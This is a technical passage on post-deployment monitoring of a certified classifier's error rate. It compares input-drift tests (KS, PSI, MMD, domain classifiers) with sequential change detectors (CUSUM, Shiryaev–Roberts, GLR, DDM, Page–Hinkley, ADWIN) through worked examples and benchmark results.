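In the running example, the operator collects 1,000 inputs, 1,000 predictions with confidence scores, and 50 checked cases each day. The checked cases matter most because the certificate limits the error rate, but there are few of them. At an error rate of 5%, a day's 50 checks contain 2.5 errors on average, and five or more on about one day in ten. The unchecked data are plentiful and cost nothing extra, but they are only indirectly related to the error rate.

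### Six signals

| Signal | Cases a day | Shifts it can reveal | Shifts it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 1,000 | Covariate shift, most label shift, broken sensors and data feeds | Concept shift with unchanged inputs |
| Learned representations | 1,000 | The same, including changes in what an image or text contains | Concept shift with unchanged inputs, and changes that the network filters out |
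| Predictions | 1,000 | Shifts that change how often the model gives each answer | Concept shift with unchanged inputs, and new errors that cancel out in the totals |
| Confidence scores | 1,000 | A move towards cases that the model finds hard | Concept shift with unchanged inputs, and confident errors |
| Checked errors | 50 | Any shift that raises the error rate, given enough time | Shifts that leave the error rate alone, and short or small rises |
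| Fixed test prompts | 179, if the operator reuses the certification cases | Changes in the model itself | Changes in the users' inputs or in the correct answers |

A learned representation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input before its last layer turns them into an answer. In a fixed model, the input determines the representation, the representation determines the confidence scores, and the scores determine the prediction. If the predictions shift, the inputs must have shifted too. But the inputs can shift without shifting the predictions, because each step can discard differences between inputs.

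In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) built a shift that could do no harm. Their chest X-ray classifiers represent each image as a vector h of 1,024 numbers and compute 18 outputs as z = Wh + b, with W and b fixed. Adding any δ for which Wδ = 0 to h leaves every output unchanged, and 1,013 of the 1,024 independent directions have this property. They moved the representations of 2,000 images along one such direction, testing three distances in each of two models. A monitor on the representations raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

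Monitoring outputs also misses some problems. A common confidence signal is the entropy of the class probabilities, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is 0.33 for a 90–10 split between two classes and 0.69 for an even one. According to DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the guide to a software library for testing data, an entropy monitor doesn't react to a change in lighting that leaves the predictions unaffected, but it also misses cases where the model is confidently wrong.

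### A harmful shift with unchanged inputs

Suppose the classifier screens payments and flags 100 of the day's 1,000 as fraudulent. Then the bank tightens its definition of fraud.

| | Payments a day | Fraudulent, old definition | Fraudulent, new definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 30 | 90 |

Under the old definition, the classifier made 20 + 30 = 50 errors a day, or 5%. Under the new one it makes 20 + 90 = 110, or 11%, which is above the certified limit. The payments are the same as before, so every statistic of the inputs is unchanged, and so is everything the model computes from them. No amount of unlabelled data would therefore reveal the higher error rate. But among the 50 cases checked each day, the expected number of errors rises from 2.5 to 5.5, provided the checkers apply the new definition.

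In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) used about 590,000 card transactions to simulate periods of 30 to 180 days without correct answers. A combination of label-free signals detected covariate and mixed shifts in every monitoring window, but never detected a concept shift with fixed inputs. Many real concept shifts probably leave some trace in the inputs, but this is unreliable for detecting fraud because fraudsters have a strong incentive to imitate ordinary payments.

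### Fixed test prompts

Operators who use a language model through a provider have another difficulty, because the provider can change the model at any time. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists model updates among the causes of shifting behaviour, along with new users, new kinds of prompts and changes in the documents that a system searches. Xie recommends computing a score for each live interaction, such as whether the user corrected the answer, and watching the scores for a change. Because such a change can come from either the users or the model, it helps to also send the model the same prompts repeatedly, so that changes in the users don't affect the results.

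Suppose the classifier is such a model, and the operator resubmits the 179 certification cases every week. It got 9 wrong at certification and 19 wrong this week, because 14 right answers have become wrong and 4 wrong ones have become right. Language models often answer with some randomness, so a few changes are normal. But if randomness were the only cause, each of the 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of 14 or more answers getting worse would be only 1.5%. The provider has probably changed something, so the certificate's assumption of a fixed model is in doubt.

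The operator should run the set several times at the start to find out how many answers change by chance. Running 179 prompts five times gives a steadier result for those prompts but no information about others. The provider also receives the prompts each week, and if they end up in the training data, the model may improve on those prompts alone. Because the prompts and their reference answers don't change after certification, a good result doesn't show whether the model can handle a new topic among users or a new definition of fraud.

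### Comparing two windows

The usual way to test unlabelled data is to compare a recent window with a reference window, normally the data from certification. The example here reuses the earlier error rates, with 23% now applying to cases from accounts less than 30 days old and 3% to all other cases. New accounts produce 10% of cases. The table shows what each of the four common methods measures on account age if only the share of new accounts changes, ignoring sampling noise.

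| Share of new accounts | Error rate | KS distance | PSI | MMD² | AUROC of a domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.016 | 0.545 |
| 10% (reference) | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 12% | 5.4% | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 7% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.020 | 0.55 |
| 35% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

The error rate falls in the first row, yet three of the measures move almost as far as they do at 20%, and the PSI moves much further. These measures track how much the windows differ, even when the difference is an improvement.

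#### Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The KS test applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, mentioned earlier for conformal scores, to any single variable. With F(x) as the share of cases at or below x, the distance is

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

If the share of new accounts doubles, the curves are furthest apart at 30 days, where their values are 0.10 and 0.20, so D = 0.10. With windows of n and m cases, a difference is significant at the 5% level if D exceeds roughly 1.36 · √((n + m)/(nm)). For two days of 1,000 cases each, this threshold is 0.061, so the test raises an alarm.

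The critical value depends only on the window sizes, not on how much harm a shift does. For two windows of 50 cases it is 0.27, which is more than the distance of 0.25 at which the error rate reaches 10%. For two months of 30,000 cases each it is 0.011, so the test will reliably flag an increase in the share of new accounts from 10% to 12%, which adds 0.4 percentage points to the error rate. One remedy is to limit the sample size artificially. DataEval counts at most 75 cases in one of its tests, so a shift must reach about 0.2 standard deviations to trigger an alarm. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) favours tracking the size of a difference over testing its significance.

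The KS test also handles only one variable at a time, so it can't detect that two inputs have become correlated if their individual distributions stay the same. An operator who runs it on many inputs has to correct for the extra false alarms.

#### Population stability index

The PSI divides a variable into bins and compares the share of reference cases in each bin, eᵢ, with the share of recent cases, aᵢ:

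PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

With two bins, accounts younger and older than 30 days, the population stability index when the share of new accounts doubles from 10% to 20% is 0.10 · ln(0.20/0.10) − 0.10 · ln(0.80/0.90) = 0.069 + 0.012 = 0.081. This is below 0.2, the value above which financial firms commonly treat a shift as significant. Solozobov criticises that convention because it lacks theoretical grounding and has no known error rates.

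The PSI measures the size of a shift, so large windows don't make it react to trivial differences, but small windows can inflate it. Against a large reference sample, chance alone adds about (number of bins − 1)/n, where n is the number of cases in the window. For ten bins and 50 cases, that is 0.18. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches from unchanged census data on adults' incomes and applied the 0.2 threshold with ten bins. The PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300. The operator in the running example should therefore compute the PSI on all 1,000 inputs, not just the 50 checked ones.

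Singh's comparison with the KS test is harder to trust. A test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days on a single input, but the tables list an average of 0.4 or fewer.

#### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD can compare many variables at once. It needs a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

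Here x and x′ are random reference cases, and y and y′ random recent ones. If the windows have the same distribution, cases are as similar across windows as within them, and the result is 0. For example, let k be 1 if two accounts are both new (under 30 days old) or both older, and 0 otherwise. If the share of new accounts rises from 10% to 20%, the average similarity is 0.82 within the reference window, 0.68 within the recent window and 0.74 across the two, so MMD² = 0.82 + 0.68 − 1.48 = 0.02.

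MMD² has no fixed scale, so the operator needs a permutation test to interpret it. Badea and colleagues pooled 200 reference images with 200 new ones, randomly split the pool into two groups 999 times, and counted how often a random split gave an MMD² at least as large as the one between the reference and new images.

The test gets weaker as the number of inputs grows. With d independent inputs, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two random cases averages 2d. If one input shifts by one standard deviation between windows, the average squared distance between cases from different windows increases by 1. That is a large change when d = 1, but when d = 100 the average rises only from 200 to 201, while the squared distances of individual pairs vary by about 28 in either direction. In Singh's experiment, MMD with default settings almost never detected a shift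 in age, one of 14 variables, even when the shift reached 20 years. The KS test, which compares each input separately, detected shifts on up to 90% of days.

#### Domain classifier

The operator can also label reference cases 0 and recent cases 1, train a second classifier to tell them apart, and test it on cases held out from training. Its AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random recent case above a random reference case, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. In the example, the best available clue is that new accounts are more common in the recent window, so

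AUROC = 0.5 + (0.20 − 0.10)/2 = 0.55

Singh set the alarm at an AUROC of 0.6, which corresponds to a 30% share of new accounts and an error rate of 9%. The method finds complicated differences and can show which cases look most unfamiliar. But it needs data for training as well as testing, so it does poorly with small windows. It can also respond to differences that don't affect the main classifier. If a software update changes the format of a record number, the AUROC can reach 1 even though the main classifier never uses that number.

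### From altered test images to hospital records

The standard early comparison of shift-detection methods is by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*. They altered sets of small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing part of one class, and counted how often each method detected the shift at the 5% significance level.

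| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier's class probabilities worked best, and anyone with a classifier already has them. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that simple KS tests, corrected for the number of tests, did about as well as the multivariate MMD. Compressing the images before applying MMD helped, as expected from the argument about high dimension.

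Rabanser and colleagues also found shifts that did no harm. In one dataset, the reference images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate. The tests also detected a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. To judge whether a shift is harmful, they suggested having a person label the cases that the domain classifier ranks as most unfamiliar, then checking the main model's accuracy on those cases. However, most of the shifts they studied were artificial, and they tested single batches rather than testing repeatedly, as a live monitor would.

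Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a real shift, the first wave of COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020, and compared 30-day periods before and during the wave. An MMD test on image representations and model outputs together detected the arrival of the disease after a delay. The model's average AUROC, here its ability to rank patients with a finding above those without, barely changed.

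Kore and colleagues then changed the patient mix artificially, with 4,000 images in each window. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18–35, but the increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30% before the test detected it. They could not explain the difference. The test also detected a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 images, but none of the increases they tried with 500. The classifier in the running example processes 4,000 cases in four days, while a small clinic might take months. Detecting cruder changes takes far less data. The monitoring experiments in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* used 100 images a day and detected a switch from adults' to children's X-rays.

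### Whether input drift predicts a loss of accuracy

Many operators monitor a model's inputs because correct answers arrive late, and they hope that an alarm means performance has dropped. *CheXstray* (2022) proposed a drift measure for chest X-ray models for this purpose. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) consider the practice common but input drift only weakly correlated with real performance loss. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) instead tests for a change in the model's risk.

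In some studies, shifts in the inputs did coincide with worse performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks feeding tubes on X-rays. When the scanner manufacturer, patient age or hospital department changed suddenly, KS tests flagged the change and the AUROC fell every time. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) describes a fraud detector whose performance declined over four successive periods while the inputs shifted, with no significant change in the relation between inputs and fraud. That relation may still have changed, since a test can easily miss such a change when fraud is rare.

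These findings don't really contradict each other. A model trained only on images from one manufacturer's scanners may well fail on another's, and any reasonable test will detect such a change. But the same tests also detect much smaller changes. Badea and colleagues applied 30 alterations to chest X-rays, including blur, rotation and changes in contrast, at three levels of severity. Their monitor on representations raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and the one on outputs in 52%. With no alteration, both had false-alarm rates of 3–7%. Because the representation monitor raises an alarm after nearly every change, mild or severe, it is little help in identifying the harmful ones.

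They also tested whether the size of each signal could predict the size of the damage for types of alteration left out of the fitting. The best signal depended on how damage was measured. For the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, the shift in the average predicted probability did best. Its predictions were off by 0.007, against 0.015 for a constant guess, and the representation signals did no better than the guess. For the loss in F1 at a fixed decision threshold, MMD on the representations did best, and the shift in predicted probability did worse than the constant guess. The classifier in the running example also decides at a fixed threshold, so its operator can't assume that outputs are the better signal. Both classifiers in the study missed the quality standard set beforehand, though two better models reproduced the basic split between detectable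 and harmful shifts.

The Canadian hospital data are ambiguous too. The stable AUROC doesn't prove that the pandemic shift was benign, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common a disease is. Under label shift, the error rate at a fixed threshold can double while the AUROC stays the same. The labels may also be unreliable, because they came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can affect such software.

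The same input shift can have different effects depending on its cause. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. If recorded activity drops because people are listening less, more of them do cancel. If it drops because a faulty database join fills the activity field with zeros, the model predicts cancellations among people who are listening as much as ever. The model may need retraining in the first case, while in the second the join may need repair. This ambiguity also complicates methods that estimate accuracy without labels, since they have to assume one cause or the other.

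For the running example, the checked errors should decide whether the certificate still holds, and the other signals should support that decision. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing for a shift first and, if there is one, testing whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance. If the first test used only inputs, it would miss the bank's new definition of fraud, and the second test would not run. The paper therefore includes a test on inputs and correct answers together, which again requires checked cases.

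Input monitoring can also protect the checks. If the operator checked a fixed quota of 45 established accounts and 5 new ones each day, the measured error rate would stay at 5% even if new accounts grew to 35% of cases and the true rate rose to 10%. Kore and colleagues describe the same problem with quotas of men and women. Choosing cases at random avoids this problem, but random checks take time to accumulate. When an input alarm sounds, the operator can have 179 fresh cases checked in one day.

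## Detecting a change as the data arrive

The operator gets 50 newly checked cases a day and could test each day's batch on its own. Suppose it raises an alarm on any day with eight or more errors. At a true error rate of 5%, this produces a false alarm about once in 314 days. If the rate jumps to 10%, each batch has a 12% chance of reaching eight errors, so the alarm takes about eight days on average. A detector that carries evidence over from day to day can nearly halve this delay without more false alarms.

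### What repeated tests waste

Suppose the system makes 6, 5, 6 and 5 errors on four consecutive days. The daily test raises no alarm because each count is below eight. But at an error rate of 5%, the probability of 22 or more errors in those 200 cases is about one in 2,000. The daily test doesn't detect this because it uses only the current day's cases.

A sliding window, such as the last 200 cases, uses more of the evidence, but the operator has to choose its length in advance. Small changes need a long window, but a short one is better for large changes because it fills with new cases sooner. Two days after a jump, half of a four-day window still consists of cases from before the jump.

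Overlapping windows also make false alarms hard to predict. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, point out that two successive windows share almost all their data, so if the first test raised no alarm, the second probably won't either. The average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed, can then be far longer than the operator intended. When it is, the threshold is too strict and real changes take longer to detect. Cobb and colleagues correct this by simulating the detector on reference data and setting a separate threshold for each of the early tests.

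### The Shewhart chart and the moving average

The daily test is a Shewhart chart, one of the oldest tools of industrial quality control. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a general form of the chart, which compares how probable the newest observation or batch is with and without a change and raises an alarm if the ratio is high enough. For the classifier, this means raising an alarm when the day's error count passes a set limit. Pollak and Krieger proved that, for a given rate of false alarms, the chart has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs. It therefore suits large, sudden faults but is slow to find small ones.

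The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) keeps a memory of past observations and lets it fade:

Zₜ = (1 − λ) · Zₜ₋₁ + λ · Xₜ

With λ = 0.2 and X as the day's error rate, today counts for 20% of the average, yesterday for 16% and the day before for 12.8%. The chart raises an alarm when Z exceeds its normal mean by more than L standard deviations. In the example, Z starts at 5%, and with L = 3 the limit settles at 8.1%. Three days with 6, 5 and 6 errors raise Z to 6.4%, 7.1% and then 8.1%, narrowly crossing the limit on the third day.

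Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, apply the EWMA to single cases, with X equal to 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. They estimate the normal error rate from the stream itself, which helps when the operator doesn't know it, but a slow rise in errors then raises the baseline too. They also give formulas for L, but the published coefficients can't all be right. At an error rate of 5% and their recommended λ of 0.2, the formula for a false alarm every 1,000 cases gives L ≈ 1.5 and a limit of 0.16. A single error lifts Z to at least 0.2, so the chart would raise an alarm at every error, or about every 20 cases. The formula for a false alarm every 400 cases gives L ≈ 3.6, although it should give a lower L than the first formula because it allows more frequent false alarms. An operator should find L by simulation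 instead.

### Deriving CUSUM from the likelihood ratio

The cumulative sum procedure, CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, decides from the data how far back to look. It starts from the log-likelihood ratio of a single observation:

ℓ(x) = ln [f₁(x) / f₀(x)]

Here f₀(x) is the probability of x before the change and f₁(x) its probability afterwards. The ratio is positive if x is more probable after the change. For a change in the classifier's error rate from 5% to 10%, the two possible values are

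- error: ln(0.10/0.05) = +0.693
- correct answer: ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054

If the change came just before case k, the evidence for it after n independent cases is the sum of ℓ from case k to case n. The operator doesn't know k, so CUSUM uses the starting point that gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative:

Wₙ = max(0, max over k ≤ n of Σ (from i = k to n) of ℓ(xᵢ))

There is no need to repeat this search for each new case. The new case adds the same amount to every sum that began earlier, so the best starting point stays the best unless its sum falls below zero, in which case the search begins afresh. This gives the recursion

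Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0

The operator raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. The table follows W through 60 checked cases.

| Next results | W afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10 correct | 0 |
| 1 error | 0.693 |
| 12 correct | 0.044 |
| 1 error | 0.737 |
| 20 correct | 0 |
| 1 error | 0.693 |
| 5 correct | 0.423 |
| 1 error | 1.116 |
| 8 correct | 0.683 |
| 1 error | 1.377 |

About 13 correct answers cancel one error. W keeps returning to zero while errors are further apart than that, and climbs once they are closer together. The four days with 22 errors in 200 cases bring W to at least 22 × 0.693 − 178 × 0.054 = 5.6, whatever the order of the errors.

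The next table compares CUSUM with the daily limit of eight errors. CUSUM's threshold is set at b = 5.4, which gives both detectors about the same average run length. The CUSUM figures are approximate.

| True error rate | Average change in W per checked case | Days to alarm, CUSUM | Days to alarm, daily test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.017 | 325 | 314 |
| 6% | −0.009 | 60 | 107 |
| 7% | −0.002 | 21 | 45 |
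| 8% | +0.006 | 10 | 23 |
| 10% | +0.021 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 15% | +0.058 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

CUSUM is about twice as fast for moderate changes, but the difference nearly disappears for a jump to 15%. Lorden proved that as false alarms become rarer, the fraction by which any other detector could shorten CUSUM's worst-case average delay shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that the operator knows the distributions before and after the change.

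Lowering the threshold, b, shortens the detection delay but makes false alarms more likely. Xie and colleagues simulate measurements with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations, a change too small to see in a plot. With b = 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later. With b = 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

### The tolerance hidden in the tuning

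At a true error rate p, the average change in W per checked case is

0.693p − 0.054(1 − p) = 0.747p − 0.054

This is positive only if p exceeds 0.054/0.747, or about 7.2%. By tuning CUSUM to a rise from 5% to 10%, the operator has therefore implicitly set a tolerance of 2.2 percentage points, not the five in the running example. Smaller rises can also trigger an alarm. At 7% the average change is slightly negative, but chance clusters of errors still push W over the threshold after about three weeks.

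In the back-test of ageing, the average error rate seven to nine months after the end of the training data was 8%, which is within the certified limit. At that rate, a CUSUM tuned to 10% would raise an alarm after about ten days, although the shift is benign. To move the break-even point to about 10%, the operator would have to tune CUSUM to a rise from 5% to 17%. Each error would then add 1.22 and each correct answer subtract 0.135. However, a harmful rise to 11% or 12% would take longer to detect, because W would climb slowly.

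The starting rate is also uncertain, because an estimate from the 179 certification cases has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the operator assumes 5% but the true rate was 7% all along, the alarm comes within a few weeks even though nothing has changed. The alarm correctly shows that the classifier was never as good as the operator thought, but it is not evidence of a shift. Checking more cases before monitoring starts reduces this problem.

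### The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure

CUSUM uses only the most favourable starting point. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all starting points instead, and its recursion is just as short:

Tₙ = (1 + Tₙ₋₁) · f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ), with T₀ = 0

For the classifier, the ratio is 2 for an error and 0.947 for a correct answer. Two correct answers followed by an error give T values of 0.947, 1.845 and 5.69. Even when nothing has changed, T grows by exactly one per case on average, so its threshold has to be much higher than CUSUM's.

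The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure comes from Shiryaev's Bayesian approach, which can assume that the change has the same small probability of occurring before each new case. Under that assumption, the best rule for a given probability of a false alarm is to raise the alarm when the probability that the change has already happened reaches a threshold. As the probability of a change before each case approaches zero, Shiryaev's statistic becomes T. Xie and colleagues report that CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both nearly achieve the shortest possible delay when false alarms are rare, so the choice between them matters less than the choice of f₁.

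### When the size of the change is unknown

An operator rarely knows in advance that the error rate will rise to 10% and not to 8% or 30%. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) handles this by choosing the most favourable new rate as well as the most favourable starting point. For a starting point with m cases and E errors since then, the most favourable rate is r = E/m. If r exceeds 5%, the evidence is

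E · ln(r/0.05) + (m − E) · ln((1 − r)/0.95)

With 12 errors in 40 cases, the observed error rate r is 30% and the GLR's evidence is 12.9, while the CUSUM tuned to 10% would have gained only 6.8. With 22 errors in 200 cases, r is 11% and the results are nearly equal, at 5.7 for the GLR and 5.6 for the CUSUM. However, the GLR needs a higher threshold because it searches over more possibilities and so finds more chance patterns.

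The GLR has no simple recursion in general, so it has to search all starting points again after each case. A common remedy is to search only the most recent ones. For 50 checks a day, or about 18,000 a year, an ordinary computer can search every starting point. Computing time matters more for streams with thousands of cases a second, where the operator can instead run several CUSUMs side by side, tuned for example to 8%, 10% and 20%, and act on whichever raises an alarm first.

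The algorithm in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of cases since the last change. After each case, a run either ends, with a probability called the hazard rate, or grows by one. An operator who checks 50 cases a day and expects a change every 100 days would set the hazard rate to 1 in 5,000. The algorithm then multiplies each run length's probability by the probability of the new case given the earlier cases in that run, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

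Suppose one possibility is that nothing has changed for 1,000 cases, with 50 errors, and another is that a change came 40 cases ago, with 6 errors since. If the operator's prior knowledge of the error rate counts as 1 error in 20 cases, the probability that the next case is an error is 51/1,020 = 5% without the change and 7/60 = 11.7% with it. An error would therefore raise the odds in favour of the recent change by a factor of 2.3, and a correct result would lower them by 7%. These factors are similar to those in CUSUM, but here the algorithm has estimated the new error rate from the data.

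This approach can also give the probability that the current error rate is above 10%, which is closer to what the certificate's holder wants to know than whether anything has changed. But that probability depends on the prior and the hazard rate, and the method doesn't guarantee an average run length. Adams and MacKay applied it to measurements from an oil well, share prices from 1972 to 1975 and the dates of coal-mining disasters. The inferred changes matched visible jumps in the well data, but the examples don't measure false alarms or delays.

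### Detecting any change in the inputs

For the 1,000 unchecked inputs a day, the operator usually can't write down f₀ or f₁, so kernel methods use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead. One detector described by Xie and colleagues computes the average MMD between the latest block of cases and several blocks of reference data, then divides it by its standard deviation when nothing has changed. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) describes the sliding-window approach as a kernel version of the Shewhart chart. Like that chart, it discards everything outside the current window.

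Kernel CUSUM accumulates the discrepancies instead. *An Evaluation of Real-time Adaptive Sampling Change Point Detection Algorithm using KCUSUM* (2024) explains that the method needs samples from before the change but no formula for the distribution before or after it. Other methods limit how much data the detector must store. NEWMA, for example, compares a fast and a slow moving average of the same transformed data, and a difference between them suggests a recent change.

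In *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection*, Jiang and Bodenham (2026) try to avoid fixing in advance how quickly a detector discounts old cases. Their method turns each case into a vector that represents its similarity to all other possible cases, and keeps a weighted average of these vectors. When a new case differs from the average, the method reduces the weight of old cases faster. It monitors the squared length of the average vector. Jiang and Bodenham report that the method performed better than several other kernel detectors on simulated and real data.

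If the kernel depends only on the difference between two cases, the detector can miss a shift that adds the same amount to every input. Such a shift leaves the length of the average vector unchanged once the old cases have faded, so the detector has to catch it while the average still mixes old and new cases. Like other monitors of the inputs, kernel detectors also have no setting that corresponds to a tolerance in the error rate.

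### DDM, Page–Hinkley and ADWIN

Software for data streams usually offers detectors that need no likelihood ratio. In the running example, the following three would all monitor the sequence of errors and correct answers.

DDM, the Drift Detection Method, computes the error rate p over all cases since the last reset and its standard error s, assuming that errors are independent. It stores the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest. By default, it raises an alarm when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by three times the stored s. Users can adjust this multiple and the minimum number of cases before the first alarm. Because p is an average over all cases since the reset, DDM detects a change more slowly after a long stable period. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 10%, DDM takes about 700 cases to raise an alarm after 5,000 stable cases, and about 1,300 after 20,000.

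The Page–Hinkley test sums each observation's difference from the running mean, less an allowance δ. It raises an alarm when the sum rises more than λ above its lowest point. Some versions multiply the sum by a forgetting factor α at every step. The test assumes that the mean was stable before the change, and δ sets the size of the rise that it ignores. If the operator replaces the running mean with a fixed 5% and sets δ = 0.022 and λ = 7.2, the test is identical to the CUSUM above, but with the tolerance stated explicitly as δ, because ℓ(x) = 0.747 · (x − 0.072).

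ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent cases and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the oldest cases and reports a change. It assumes that observations are independent and lie within fixed limits, such as 0 and 1. Its main setting is a confidence level, also called δ, and a smaller value means fewer false alarms but slower detection. The operator doesn't have to choose a window length or specify the new error rate. After 5,000 stable cases, the usual implementation with δ = 0.002 needs roughly 700 more cases to detect a jump in the error rate from 5% to 10%, which takes two weeks at 50 cases a day. The CUSUM above, with its own threshold, needs less than five days because the operator has set it up for a particular kind of change.

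### What the benchmarks show

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare such detectors. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point in the second half of the stream. They repeated this 50 times for each combination of dataset and type of change. An alarm counted as correct if it came within a set number of cases of the change, which ranged from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset. They tuned each detector on six datasets and tested it on the seventh.

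The table gives average F1 scores for sudden changes, where F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes detected. SEED and STEPD compare recent error rates with earlier ones, while ABCD(X) monitors only the inputs.

| Detector | High values of one input disappear | Input columns change places | One class becomes rarer | One class gets a new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
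| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| CUSUM | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

ABCD(X) almost always detects rearranged input columns but scores zero on relabelled classes, as expected, because this concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged. The other scores are low, even for the best detectors. One likely reason is that the classifier in the test kept learning from every new case, so its error rate could recover before the detector had enough evidence. The frozen classifier in the running example can't recover this way, so a lasting rise in its error rate should be easier to detect.

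A high detection rate can also be misleading. The GMA detector found 97–100% of the changes, but only 5–8% of its alarms were correct. Under gradual change, DDM found 69–89% of the changes, with a share of false alarms similar to GMA's.

Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that Page–Hinkley has fundamental limitations, since tuning didn't help, but their settings leave room for doubt. The lowest threshold λ they tried was 30, compared with 7.2 for the CUSUM above, in the same units. Half of their forgetting factors α were 0.9 or lower. If α multiplies the running sum, as in common implementations, the sum can't exceed 1/(1 − α). That limit is at most 10 for these values, so detectors using them could never raise an alarm. The results also vary with the classifier. On one dataset, Page–Hinkley's F1 was 0 with two of the five classifiers and 0.78 with another, close to the best score of 0.82.

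Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) focus on this dependence in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark*. They scored detectors on one artificial stream with gradual changes. The score was the time between false alarms divided by the detection delay, reduced for missed changes.

| Classifier | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
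| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

DDM ranks first with one classifier and last with another, so Iovine and colleagues used a simple classifier for their main comparison. It predicts the most common class among recent, similar cases, and they ran it in nine configurations. They tested ten detectors, all with default settings, on 16 datasets. ADWIN detected the most changes and was among the fastest, but it raised many false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but were slow. Iovine and colleagues rate Page–Hinkley more favourably than the other benchmark does, partly because a low false-alarm rate improves a detector's score in their comparison.

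Neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a monitor for a certificate. An operator would learn more by replaying an archive of the classifier's own checked errors, adding changes of a known size, and comparing detectors at the same average run length.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

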